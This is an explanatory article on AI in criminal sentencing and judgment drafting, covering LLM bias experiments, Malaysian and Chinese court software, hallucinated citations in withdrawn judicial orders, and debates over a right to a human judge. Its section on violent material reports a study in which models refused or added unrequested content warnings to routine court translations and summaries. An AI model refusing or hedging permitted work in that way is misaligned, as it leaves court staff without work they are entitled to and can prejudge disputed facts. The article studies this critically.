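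The test was easier than a court's work in some respects, because the researchers had removed cases with more than one charge and cases that ended in a death sentence, life imprisonment or no prison term. But they used a small model and expect that larger ones may do better. Perfect accuracy is also impossible if judges disagree with each other. If half of all judges would give an offender two years and the other half four, even a system with complete information about the law and the case would be wrong about half the time. A score of 46% may therefore be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks.

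Bands also hide the size of errors. A prediction of nine and a half months for an offender sentenced to eight and a half falls in the wrong band, but a prediction of eleven years for one sentenced to fifteen falls in the right band. *LegalChainReasoner* (2025), which describes a system that predicts the sentence and writes the reasoning together, therefore measures errors on a continuous scale.

### Changing one fact at a time

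General-purpose LLMs have made very large errors in predicting sentence lengths. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue et al., 2025) gave 16 models the facts of real Chinese cases and asked for a sentence. Their answers differed from the courts' sentences by an average of 65 months, and the average percentage error was 219%. A prediction that is too low can be off by at most 100%, so the models must often have been much too harsh. Most of them were small or medium-sized and had no access to sentencing guidelines, so a purpose-built system should do much better.

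The researchers' main aim was to find out whether irrelevant facts changed the sentence. They took 1,100 judgments, changed one detail at a time, and asked for a new sentence after each change. A theft by a man, for example, became an identical theft by a woman. The details covered 65 characteristics, including the defendant's wealth, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial online. The researchers excluded crimes for which a characteristic could be legally relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. They ended up with 177,100 versions of the facts. This design isolates bias better than comparing the sentences that real men and women receive, because men and women may commit different crimes.

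For each model and characteristic, the researchers fitted an equation of this form:

ln(sentence in months + 1) = a + b × (changed detail) + c × (which judgment) + error

The term for the judgment accounts for everything that stays the same between versions, so b measures the effect of the changed detail. But the researchers tested 96 changes on each model, and at the 10% significance level about ten would look significant by chance. So they counted the significant results for each model and calculated the probability of getting that many by chance. In the main test, 14 of 15 models had more significant results than chance could plausibly explain.

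On average, changing a characteristic altered the sentence in more than 15% of judgments. Women generally got lighter sentences where the defendant's sex made a difference, and people registered in the countryside tended to get heavier ones where household registration did. Studies of human judges have found both patterns. The level of the court was one of the most common sources of bias, possibly because higher courts hear more serious cases and the models associated the court itself with long sentences.

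Hu and colleagues also found that more accurate models were more biased. This makes sense if the judges were biased too, because a model that reproduces their leniency towards women will better predict the sentences they gave. Newer and larger models were no fairer than the others, though all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

### Malaysia's courts try it

Malaysia's system is older and much simpler. Sarawak Information Systems, a state government company, built it for the courts of Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo. Members of the courts' AI committee told Mohd Nizam that the project, including consultation, took about six months. The software used cases from 2014 to 2019, and the pilot covered drug possession and rape, for which the courts had plenty of data.

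A magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of Sabah, first used the software on 19 February 2020, in two cases of methamphetamine possession. The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders* describes a huge courtroom screen that displayed the recommendation. Christopher Moinol, who had 0.16 grams, got the nine months the software recommended. Denis Modili had only 0.01 grams, but the software recommended ten months. His lawyer, Hamid Ismail, asked for less than five. The magistrate wanted to deter other offenders. She imposed 12 months, to run alongside an eight-month sentence Modili was already serving for drug use, according to Malay Mail's *In a local first, Sabah court gives out sentence assisted by AI* (2020).

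It isn't clear why the man with a sixteenth of the drugs got the higher recommendation. His record may have been worse, since magistrates enter an offender's earlier convictions. They also enter age, nationality, occupation, marital status and, in drug cases, the quantity, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Malaysia* (2026). In *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*, the Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak, Abang Iskandar, gave Liew a slightly different list that includes gender and "past acquittals". Unless he meant past convictions, the software was using charges that a court had cleared the defendant of.

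The software recommended a ten-month sentence for Modili with a probability of 54%, a retired Federal Court judge recalled in Bernama's *AI Must Remain As An Assistive Tool, Not Decision Maker* (2025). The public record doesn't explain the figure well, and Khong and Ho (2022), in their commentary on the case, *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, had to hypothesise what the system consisted of and what its percentage meant. If it was the estimated chance that a court would impose ten months, the software also put the chance of a different sentence at 46%. A magistrate who saw "ten months" on a screen could easily miss how weak that recommendation was.

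In July 2021, the Federal Court's registrar announced that magistrates and Sessions Court judges in Peninsular Malaysia, where most Malaysians live, would start using the technology too. The first phase began in Kuala Lumpur and nearby Shah Alam with 20 offences. *Digitalisation of Judiciary in Malaysia* (2022), by See, Sanghvi and colleagues, lists them as eight Penal Code offences, eight traffic offences and four drug offences. The plan was to add 30 more from August and then, between January and April 2022, the other offences in the courts' electronic records.

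The recommendations used in Peninsular Malaysia were based on past sentences from Sabah and Sarawak, the Malaysian states on Borneo, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. They could make sentencing on the peninsula more consistent with sentencing on Borneo, but a magistrate in Kuala Lumpur could not use them to see how other magistrates there were sentencing.

Few cases that mention the software have been reported. These are the ones with published figures:

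| Defendant | Offence | Recommended | Imposed | On appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Moinol, 2020 | 0.16 g methamphetamine | 9 months | 9 months | No appeal reported |
| Denis Modili, 2020 | 0.01 g methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months | Reduced |
| Adrian Kheung, 2021 | Voluntarily causing hurt | Fine of RM800 to RM1,000 | Fine of RM1,800 | No appeal reported |
| Sukerdi bin Damit, appeal decided 2025 | 0.07 g methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months | Upheld |

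The High Court reduced Modili's sentence without giving reasons, so it is unclear whether the software played any part in the reduction. Sukerdi argued on appeal that the ten months the software recommended was excessive. The High Court replied that the magistrate had applied the right principles and considered everything relevant. Appeal courts normally review sentences this way, but the review doesn't settle whether the software's recommendations for tiny amounts of drugs are too high. In the three drug cases, the recommendation barely changed with the amount.

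The national trial was due to end in April 2022. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's account, which runs to July 2026, courts in several states were using the tools. The school found no mandatory AI training for judges and no rules specifically on AI in criminal proceedings. The government planned to introduce a general AI bill in the second half of 2026, but the material published by July didn't mention criminal procedure.

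### The lawyers' objections and the courts' replies

At the first hearing, Hamid objected that the court should consider only material presented in court. He also invoked the constitution's guarantees of personal liberty and equality before the law. He accepted that the magistrate could ignore the recommendation but feared it might influence her anyway. According to Gempak's *Malaysian judiciary makes history using artificial intelligence*, she replied that the software would help by analysing past cases, and went ahead.

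David Wong, then Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak, told reporters that lawyers were entitled to object and that the constitutional question should be tested in court. The unexplained reduction of Modili's sentence did not settle that question. Wong also thought the software was fairer to defendants, because the court had told the accused his likely sentence and then let him decide whether to maintain his guilty plea. Previously, he would have had only a rough idea of the sentence.

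Kitson Foong, a senior lawyer, told Free Malaysia Today (*Malaysian Bar troubled over judges using AI for sentencing*, 2021) he was worried that defendants who expected harsh sentences would contest the charges, and trials would take up more time. Wong and Foong could both be right, because a defendant who knows the likely sentence can make a better choice about how to plead, and that choice may be to go to trial.

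Malaysia's Bar Council, which represents lawyers, complained that it had not seen the peninsula's guideline or had a chance to comment on it before the launch. See and colleagues point out that the courts of Sabah and Sarawak had consulted lawyers regularly, so this complaint was about the system's extension to the peninsula. Muhammad Rafique Rashid Ali of the council's criminal law committee also feared that sentencing would become a technical exercise. Foong asked whether the software would consider a defendant's family background. See and colleagues found that even when the software had a field for a fact, it could leave out most of the fact's meaning. In rape cases, for example, it recorded the victim's psychological distress only as "yes" or "no".

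The courts usually replied that the recommendation was not binding. The registrar called it a "quick guide and reference" in The Star's *AI sentencing guideline to be implemented this month in the peninsula* (2021). Abang Iskandar acknowledged that the software might miss what was unique about a case and said that judges could then depart from its recommendation. The AI committee told Mohd Nizam that it had selected the factors lawyers plead most often, and that judges could consider the rest themselves.

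That is reasonable in principle but hard to do well. Suppose the judge knows about the woman's drug treatment and normally takes two months off for it. If half the offenders in the past cases were also in treatment, their average already includes part of that reduction, and taking the full two months off ten would count that part twice. The judge would have to know how common treatment was in the past cases, but the software didn't record that.

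The developer removed race from the software to try to reduce bias. Chandran's *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* reports that the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, considered this valuable but insufficient. The software still used nationality and occupation, either of which may correlate with ethnicity. Defendants also couldn't inspect the model because the AI committee treated it as commercially sensitive, much as Northpointe does with COMPAS. The committee planned for the judiciary to own the model eventually so that defendants could see how it worked.

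Hamid later told Chandran that "the AI acts like a senior judge" and that young, inexperienced magistrates might accept its recommendations without question. The institute's figures suggest that they often didn't, since judges in the pilot followed the recommendation in only a third of cases.

### China's similar-case systems

Chinese courts have tied past sentences more closely to judges' everyday work. National guidelines already tell judges to choose a starting point and adjust it by percentages for facts such as a confession, so software can follow much of the official method. Xiao Baogong, a commercial product for judges and prosecutors, works this way. It identifies the relevant facts, finds similar cases and suggests a sentence.

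When a defendant admits guilt and accepts punishment, the prosecutor proposes a sentence, which Chinese law says the court should generally adopt. If the prosecutor and the judge use the same software, their figures will probably agree, but the judge's figure is not an independent check on the prosecutor's.

Shanghai's 206 System takes its name from 6 February 2017, when the central authorities told the city's courts to develop it. The technology company iFlytek helped build it. The system connects police, prosecutors and courts, and its main purpose is to check evidence, for example by flagging when a file lacks a document normally required for the charge. It also finds similar cases and provides a reference sentence.

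Some Chinese courts, including those in Jiangsu province, have used software that compares the sentence in a draft judgment with those in similar past cases and issues an alert if the difference exceeds a set limit. For example, it might flag a draft sentence of eighteen months if similar offenders received between eight and twelve. The alert may also go to the judge's superiors, who can ask about the case before the court issues its judgment.

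In July 2022, the *South China Morning Post* reported that China's Supreme People's Court required judges to consult AI on every case and to explain in writing whenever they rejected its recommendation. The court's published rules don't support this as a description of national law. Its July 2020 guidance on similar cases requires a search only in certain situations:

- the judge plans to refer the case to a meeting of specialist judges or to the court's adjudication committee;
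- the law on the point is unclear or unsettled;
- a court president or division head orders a search;
- the case needs one for some other reason.

In these situations, the judge must present the search results to colleagues or in a written report for the file. Under the guidance, if a party relies on one of the "guiding cases" that the Supreme People's Court has selected, the court must state in its judgment whether it follows that case and why. Other similar cases are only for reference, and the judge can respond to them less formally. These duties apply to earlier judgments, however the judge finds them, and not to a sentence that software has calculated.

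A 2017 rule for the Supreme People's Court's own judges is closer to the newspaper's account. It required them to search for similar cases in all their work, and to refer a case for further discussion if the proposed decision would change the court's approach. But the rule did not apply to the thousands of lower courts where nearly all sentencing happens. The court's December 2022 general rules on AI also allow judges to decline AI assistance. Local practice may still be stricter, and a judge whose superior receives an alert may have to explain the draft even if no national rule requires it.

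### Ignoring a recommendation or justifying a departure

Judges in Malaysia don't have to explain why they depart from the software's recommendation, which protects their freedom but makes the software hard to evaluate. A magistrate who imposes twelve months when the software recommends ten may have seen a fact that it missed, or may be harsher than average. Without an explanation, developers can't tell whether to add a field to the software, and the defendant can't tell what to challenge on appeal.

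The legal scholar Vincent Chiao, whose proposal Mohd Nizam adapts, would require judges who depart from the recommendation to explain why the case is unusual. He thinks this would stop them from rubber-stamping it. It could easily have the opposite effect, because a judge with thirty cases that day has a good reason to agree with the software when disagreeing means writing a page of reasons. Courts could reduce this imbalance by requiring reasons for every sentence, including those that match the recommendation.

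The effect of an explanation also depends on who reads it. Reasons in a public judgment help the defendant appeal and let other judges disagree openly. An explanation to a superior who controls promotions puts pressure on the judge, and the defendant may never learn about it.

The Chinese alert has one advantage over Malaysia's screen because it comes after the judge has drafted a sentence. Anchoring is therefore less likely to affect the judge's first view, at least if no recommendation came earlier. A court could combine this timing with the freedom Malaysian judges have by showing the comparison only after the judge has recorded a provisional sentence, and letting the judge keep that sentence.

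### Consistency and inherited errors

Inconsistent sentencing is a serious injustice. If two people commit the same crime in the same circumstances, and one gets six months while the other gets fourteen because they had different judges, the second has a legitimate complaint even if fourteen months is within the law. Chiao argues that judges are inconsistent partly because they don't know what sentences their colleagues give, and that a recommendation would provide this information. Critics reply that software based on past sentences will repeat past errors. The strength of this objection depends on the type of error.

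Suppose five judges would give the same offender 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 months. The software recommends the average, 10 months, and each judge moves halfway towards it, so the sentences become 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 months. If 10 months is the right sentence, this halves each judge's error and reduces the average error from 2.4 months to 1.2, so the critics' objection fails.

Now suppose the right sentence is six months and the judges as a group are too harsh. The average error is four months both with and without the software. With it, the harshest judge's sentence falls from 14 months to 12, but the one judge who had chosen the right sentence gives eight months instead of six. The software doesn't remove errors that most judges share, and the agreement among judges makes those errors harder to notice.

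The effect on discrimination is more complicated because it depends on what information the software uses. Suppose judges have given one ethnic group twelve months and another, of equal size, eight months for the same conduct. Software that has no information about ethnicity, or about anything correlated with it, would recommend ten months for both. Judges who followed it would discriminate less than before. This is the best argument for a simple tool like Malaysia's, provided its fields exclude such information. The whole file contains many more clues to ethnicity, and Hu and colleagues' results suggest that an LLM reading it may use them. But the simple tool avoids those clues by leaving out most of the file, including facts like the woman's drug treatment.

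Published sentencing guidelines can also make judges more consistent, and people can argue with them. For example, if a guideline states that a family asleep in the house makes a burglary worse, a lawyer can dispute how much worse. *Beyond black boxes and biases* points out that an AI system may weigh all the facts at once, which makes the result hard to assess or challenge. However, writing guidelines for every offence takes years, and judges can still apply them differently.

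Past sentences also go out of date. Charles Hector Fernandez, a Malaysian human rights lawyer, told Chandran that sentences change with the times and with public opinion. Suppose judges who used to give ten months for a tiny amount of drugs come to believe that six is enough. If they move halfway towards a ten-month recommendation calculated from old cases, they will give eight. If the developers then replace the old cases with the new ones, the recommendation falls to eight and the judges give seven, so sentences approach six months only gradually. If the developers never update the data, the judges will keep giving eight.

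## How AI drafts a judgment, and how drafts go wrong

A draft judgment is harder to correct than a sentencing recommendation. A judge who thinks a recommended sentence is too high can impose a lower one. A draft judgment contains hundreds of statements about the facts, the arguments and the law, and the judge has to find the wrong ones before correcting them.

### Fixed text and generated text

In older drafting systems, lawyers write the paragraphs in advance. A clerk answers questions about the case, such as how late a flight was and whether the airline blames the weather. The software then puts the matching paragraphs in order and fills in the names and sums. A court in Frankfurt uses such a system for air-passenger claims. The software can't invent a precedent, because a person wrote every sentence it can produce. But it will insert the wrong paragraph if the clerk gives a wrong answer,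 and it has no paragraph for an argument the lawyers didn't foresee.

An LLM writes new text for each case, so it can respond to an unforeseen argument, but nobody has checked that text before it reaches the judge.

Some systems combine the two methods. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, built one so that LLMs could take the entrance examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The LLM picked out facts such as the date of the appeal and the fee paid. Ordinary code then calculated the deadline and chose prewritten sentences to explain whether the appeal met the formal requirements. The LLM wrote the rest.

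### From the case file to a draft

Suppose a landlord keeps a deposit of €1,200 because of a stained carpet, and the tenant sues to get it back. She argues that the stain was there when she moved in. She also argues, in a single sentence on page 40 of the file, that the landlord missed the legal deadline for making deductions.

The system first has to summarise the file. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, gives the parties' filings to an AI tool and gets back a timeline that would take a law clerk 30 minutes to an hour to produce, as Wu reports in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*. In an age discrimination case, he might upload all the evidence and ask for any statements that appear discriminatory. This is a quick way to search a large file, but it lists evidence for only one side, and he would have to ask separately for statements that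 point the other way. Omissions are a bigger danger because the summary doesn't show what it left out. If the summary of the deposit case omits the sentence on page 40, the draft will discuss the carpet at length and miss the argument on which the tenant should have won.

A summary can also get facts wrong. Karp and colleagues tested their system's fact-finding on 101 past cases. The best model, GPT-4.1, got each of 16 items right in 95% to 100% of cases. But if errors on different items were independent, about a quarter of the cases would contain at least one error.

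Some errors come from the design. When the examination paper didn't mention a formal requirement, the Polish system treated it as met. When the paper showed that something was missing, the draft normally stated that the Chamber had asked for it and received it in time. This is reasonable in an examination, where the examiner leaves out whatever doesn't matter, but in a real judgment it would be an invented finding of fact.

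The next step is to list the issues. For each allegation, the Polish system recorded the rule allegedly broken, the facts relied on, a general question to research, and whether there was enough information to decide. The last entry is a useful precaution because an LLM asked for a decision will usually give one, and might dismiss an allegation that a court would want more evidence about.

The system then searches for relevant law. Karp and colleagues split past rulings, official summaries and a commentary on the procurement statute into passages of at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and searched them by wording and meaning. Short passages can mislead out of context. For example, a judgment may set out a landlord's argument on page 3 and reject it on page 13. If the search returns only the passage from page 3, the draft may cite the judgment in support of an argument the court rejected.

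Once the facts, issues and law are in place, the LLM writes the text. The Polish system proposed an outcome for each allegation, wrote reasons for it, and combined the results in the format of the Chamber's rulings. In other systems the judge supplies the outcome. Developers can also give the model earlier judgments to imitate, so that the draft follows the court's template or the style of the judge who will sign it. This saves editing, but it may also remove strange phrasing that would have led the judge to check the draft more closely.

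Finally, a person or software checks the citations. Software can confirm that a case exists and contains the quotation, but deciding whether the case supports the point takes legal judgment. According to Wu, a 2024 Stanford study found that specialised legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters made mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries, though both companies say the tools have improved significantly since then.

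### Violent material

Criminal files contain material that developers train some models to avoid. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) worked with the Swiss Federal Supreme Court to study this problem. The court's staff use small models on its own computers for draft translations and short summaries. The researchers selected 100 especially severe passages from the court's published criminal rulings, 89 of them in a category covering sexual content and minors. They prepared each passage in four languages and wrote 5,200 requests to translate or summarise the passages. They sent every request three times to each of five models dating from 2024 to 2026.

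OpenAI's GPT-OSS refused 14.7% of the summaries and 7% of the translations. Meta's Llama 3.3 refused about 7% of each. Google's Gemma 4 hardly ever refused, but it added a content warning to 26.5% of its translations. Alibaba's Qwen3 neither refused nor added warnings, so a court can avoid much of the problem by choosing a different model. These rates are for the worst passages, and most of the court's rulings contain no such passages.

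A refusal wastes time, but the clerk notices it. A warning can do more harm because it can prejudge a disputed fact. One of the models introduced a passage by calling the events "a horrific act of sexual abuse", which treats the abuse as fact even if the defendant disputes that it happened. A model might also tone down what a witness described without flagging the change. The researchers tried to measure this too, but dropped the measure because their AI graders could not score it consistently. Telling the model that it was working for a court reduced refusals. Modifying the model eliminated them but weakened its safeguards against harmful requests.

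### Convincing reasons for a wrong result

A careful reader can catch most drafting errors. An invented precedent is missing from the law reports, and a misread date doesn't match the file. Omissions are harder to catch. Suppose the draft in the deposit case rules for the landlord and accurately quotes five real precedents in his favour, but leaves out three better ones for the tenant. Every sentence in the draft is true, so the judge would have to research the question again to discover the mistake, which is the work the draft was meant to save.

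Weak reasoning is harder to spot in an LLM's draft because the writing is good. A law clerk who can't quite justify a conclusion often writes a vague paragraph where the main argument should be, but an LLM rarely does.

The Polish examination shows how misleading this can be. After the human candidates finished, Karp and colleagues gave three models from 2025 the same exam, under the same time limits and without correcting the output. In the written part, the models had to write a judgment on a set of facts. The official jury marked the results out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. The researchers also had another LLM, GPT-4o, mark them using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

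| Model | Jury's mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a small Polish model) | 8 | 85 |

All three drafts also contained errors serious enough to disqualify them whatever their marks. The jury gave each model zero out of 30 for its use of legal provisions. The drafts cited provisions that didn't apply and at least one that doesn't exist. GPT-4.1's draft addressed a legal problem that the facts didn't raise. Claude's draft mostly reached the right result, but its reasons contradicted one another. Even so, the drafts at first seemed legally sound to the jury, and GPT-4.1's looked almost professional.

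GPT-4o gave all three models 28 out of 30 in the category where the jury gave them zero. A court that used a model like this to check its drafts would have been reassured about all three.

The examination involved only one case and one attempt per model, so the exact marks mean little. The models are also out of date, and newer ones have done much better at reaching the right result. In *Judge AI* (2025), law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied whether the ruling under appeal followed precedent and whether the defendant was described sympathetically. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the reverse was true of the judges.

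Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated the exercise with GPT-5, released in August 2025, using a car accident case that 61 federal judges had decided in another experiment. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so much less often. This is strong evidence that an LLM can apply the law to a clear set of facts. It is weaker evidence that an LLM can draft from a real file, because the researchers had already selected the facts and the relevant law, and it is during that selection that a draft can miss an argument deep in the file. Posner told Wu that judges can't gamble on a technology that is known to hallucinate.

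Models released since GPT-5 are stronger still, so the Polish marks are a poor guide to what a court would get from a leading model in December 2026. Better models should make fewer errors, but the rest may be harder to find, because obvious ones such as invented provisions are likely to disappear first.

### Two American orders withdrawn

The best-known failures so far involve errors that were easy to check. On 30 June 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a lawsuit in which shareholders accused the drug company CorMedix of misleading investors. Three weeks later, CorMedix's lawyer sent him a list of mistakes in the opinion, which the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* sets out. The opinion attributed quotations to decisions that didn't contain them, and statements to the defendants that nobody had accused them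 of making. It also misstated the outcomes of three earlier cases.

In all three, the opinion described the court as allowing a lawsuit to proceed when the court had dismissed it. Each mistake supported the result Neals reached. This may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect from an LLM asked to find support for a conclusion.

Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. By then, lawyers in another shareholder lawsuit had cited it as authority. In a letter that October, Neals (2025) explained that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the office's rules and without telling anyone. Someone had then published an early draft that had not gone through the usual review. Neals had announced the ban only by word of mouth and has since put it in writing. That makes the rule clearer but doesn't make secret use easier to detect.

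The replacement opinion in *Levon v. CorMedix Inc* (Neals, 2025) reached the same result in August. Its footnote about the withdrawn draft doesn't mention AI. The unchanged result may mean that the false citations made no difference, or that a judge is reluctant to reverse a decision after announcing it.

Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued the second order on 20 July 2025, temporarily blocking a state law against diversity programmes. The order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and relied on declarations from four people with no connection to the lawsuit, according to MeriTalk. Wingate replaced it three days later. When the state's attorney general asked what had happened, Wingate replied that "No further explanation is warranted", according to Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use*.

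Both judges explained what had happened only after Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them. The committee published their replies in *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order from public court filings, and that his office, like Neals's, had published an unreviewed draft by mistake. He maintained that the errors were failures to confirm information and did not affect the core legal reasoning. This understates the errors, because the order relied on evidence from people who had nothing to do with the case.

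A second clerk now reviews every draft in Wingate's office, and staff attach a printout of each cited case. The printouts would have exposed most of the errors in the CorMedix opinion. Catching the unconnected declarations would have required checking the case file, so the second clerk has to read that as well.

In both cases the parties' lawyers found the mistakes. In August 2025, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed nearly 250 legal cases involving AI hallucinations, but only four concerned judges' own rulings, according to The Washington Times (2025). Most of the rest were presumably lawyers' filings, which both the court and the other side have reason to check. Fewer people check a judge's citations, so the true number of rulings with hallucinations is probably higher.

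### The conviction in Chubut

In June 2025, a judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, sentenced Raúl Payalef to two and a half years in prison for robbing a flat. His lawyer appealed, arguing that the evidence was too weak. The appeal court noticed a line in Spanish just above Part IV of the judgment, which translates as "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

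Part IV dealt with the defence's objections to the two main pieces of evidence, which were security camera footage and an expert report comparing the man in it with Payalef. In October 2025 the appeal court, the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial (*Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A*, 2025), although neither side had raised the use of AI. The court did not know which tool the judge had used or what he had asked for, so it could not trace his reasoning. It thought he had probably delegated the decision. At the very least, he had signed the text without reading it properly. The court acknowledged that it would never have discovered any of this without the leftover line.

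The line is weaker evidence of delegation than it seems. "Re-edited" implies an earlier version, which the judge may have written himself before asking the AI to tidy it up. The appeal court had a better clue in the last paragraph of Part IV, which reads as if the judge had weighed the evidence before deciding whether it was admissible, although human judges make that mistake too.

On 13 March 2026, the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the annulment in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. Under the province's code of criminal procedure, a court can annul a judgment only if a defect substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm, and the appeal court had shown neither. The highest court held that a judge's deliberations are secret and the judge doesn't have to account for the materials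 used in them. An appeal court should examine the reasons in the judgment and treat them as the judge's own. The province's rules on AI still bind judges, but breaking them doesn't automatically invalidate a judgment.

This ruling treats AI like a law clerk, whose contribution an appeal court doesn't investigate either. This approach works well enough for errors that show in the text, but not for convincing reasons given for a result the judge never thought through. The highest court also left Payalef's own complaint unresolved, sending the case back to a new panel of appeal judges to decide whether the evidence was good enough. The trial judge was to face an investigation, according to a newspaper report reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *The judge in Esquel who used Chat to draft a sentence* (2025).

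Colombia's Supreme Court took a stricter view of a premature draft. A signed verdict with witness testimony, legal analysis and conclusions about the defendant's guilt appeared in a criminal case before the trial court had finished hearing the evidence. The trial court replied that someone had uploaded the file by mistake and that it was not a final decision. The Supreme Court still moved the case to another judge but let the earlier stages of the trial stand, El Cronista reports in *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial*. According to the headline, AI wrote the verdict, but the objection would be the same if a clerk had typed it. AI makes the problem more likely because a full draft now takes minutes, so there is less reason to wait for the last witness.

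### How many judges draft with AI

In the United States, few federal judges say they draft rulings with AI. In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 of the country's 1,738 federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 responded (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). More than 60% of the respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so daily or weekly.

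Research was the most common use, at 30%. Only two judges (1.8%) said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. Another 2.7% used it to edit such documents, and 4.5% used it to inform decisions. The most widely used tool was Westlaw's AI research service, owned by Thomson Reuters.

These figures may be too low. Fifteen judges who had just reported using particular AI tools said in the next question that they didn't use AI in their work. Judges also have reasons not to admit to drafting with AI, especially after the publicity about Neals and Wingate, and more than three quarters of the sample did not reply. On the other hand, judges interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. Rodriguez, one of the survey's co-authors, is an enthusiastic user. He and two state judges, one of whom is testing a tool for judges called Learned Hand, told Wu that they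 sometimes draft rulings with AI, but only after deciding the case.

Judges know even less about what their staff do. In the survey, 39.8% said others in their office used AI for research, and several added that they didn't know whether their staff used it at all. One judge described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases the AI's memo cited were fake. A fifth of the judges formally prohibited their staff from using AI, a third permitted it, and most of the others discouraged it or had no official policy.

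## Why some judiciaries refuse, and what their rules forbid

Later models may make very few errors even with real case files, which would weaken many of the objections to them. Some judges would still refuse to let software decide a case or write the reasons, because they think a court owes people more than a correct answer.

### The right to a human judge

The fullest statement of this view by a judge comes from a South African dispute over school fees. A wealthy divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a public one. An acting judge (a practising lawyer who sits temporarily) refused, and in March 2026 ordered that the children stay at the private school while the father tried to appeal. His judgment relied five times on a nonexistent case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA". Other citations led to unrelated cases, and some quotations included sentences from judgments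 he had not named. He attributed some of the false references to the mother's junior lawyer, who had not supplied them.

In *FJL v TGO* (2026), three judges of the High Court of South Africa heard the father's challenge and all upheld the order. Two saw no need to discuss AI. The third, Ingrid Opperman, thought AI was the most plausible source of the invented case, but she made no finding because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to explain. She wrote that if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have held that the father's constitutional rights had been infringed. Section 34 of South Africa's constitution gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided in a fair public hearing before a court or another independent tribunal. In her view, a judge who leaves the decision to a robot denies the parties that hearing and breaks the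 oath of office.

Accuracy does not answer this objection. Suppose software correctly predicts that the judge would rule against the father, and the judge signs the ruling without considering his arguments. The father gets the right result, but no judge has heard him. *The right to a human judge*, an analysis of the case by the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, also cites the constitution in support, which lets any qualified "woman or man" become a judicial officer and requires that person to take an oath. The phrase "woman or man" is weaker evidence than it looks, because its drafters were probably trying to include women rather than exclude software. The firm's better argument relies on a 2025 Constitutional Court ruling that a fair hearing includes proper consideration of the case.

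The best reply is that this right concerns who decides, and leaves judges free to use AI for other work. Opperman largely agrees. She reviewed the position in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States and found general acceptance of AI as an assistant, including for "drafting support", provided that the judge verifies the output. She found no reported case in which a judge had openly left the outcome to AI. Her opinion therefore supports a ban on machine decisions but not a ban on all AI drafting. It isn't binding, because the result of the case did not depend on it.

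The right would be hard to enforce anyway. Webber Wentzel points out that South African judges' deliberations are confidential and that courts presume judges keep their oath unless cogent evidence shows otherwise. The father's lawyers had an undisputed list of the acting judge's false citations, but even that did not prove he had used AI. If his citations had been correct, the lawyers would have had no evidence to show the court.

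### Help from a clerk

Critics also object that the law gives judges the power to decide cases and doesn't let them delegate it. Under the High Court of Gujarat's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial and Court Administration* (2026, reproduced in full by TaxGuru), a judge's responsibility for an order "cannot be delegated, shared with, or diminished" by AI. The usual reply is that judges have always had help, and that using an LLM is no different from using a clerk.

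South Africa's courts once had to decide how much work an arbitrator (a private judge appointed under a contract) may leave to an assistant. In 1999 Peter Reynolds, an attorney with some forty years' experience, arbitrated a dispute over the sale of a pharmaceutical benefits business, assisted by a trainee, Dario Milo. Reynolds rejected the sellers' claims. The sellers then saw the bill, learned how much Milo had done, and asked the courts to set the award aside, arguing that it was Milo's work.

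In *Total Support Management (Pty) Ltd and Another v Diversified Health Systems* (2002), the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa refused to set aside an arbitrator's award that another person had first drafted. It held that an arbitrator may not delegate the decision, and that the question is "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". The arbitrator, Reynolds, had discussed the merits with Milo throughout and told him what result he intended. Milo then wrote a first draft while Reynolds was away. Reynolds disagreed with parts of the draft and spent 15 hours considering it, rewriting it and discussing it with Milo.

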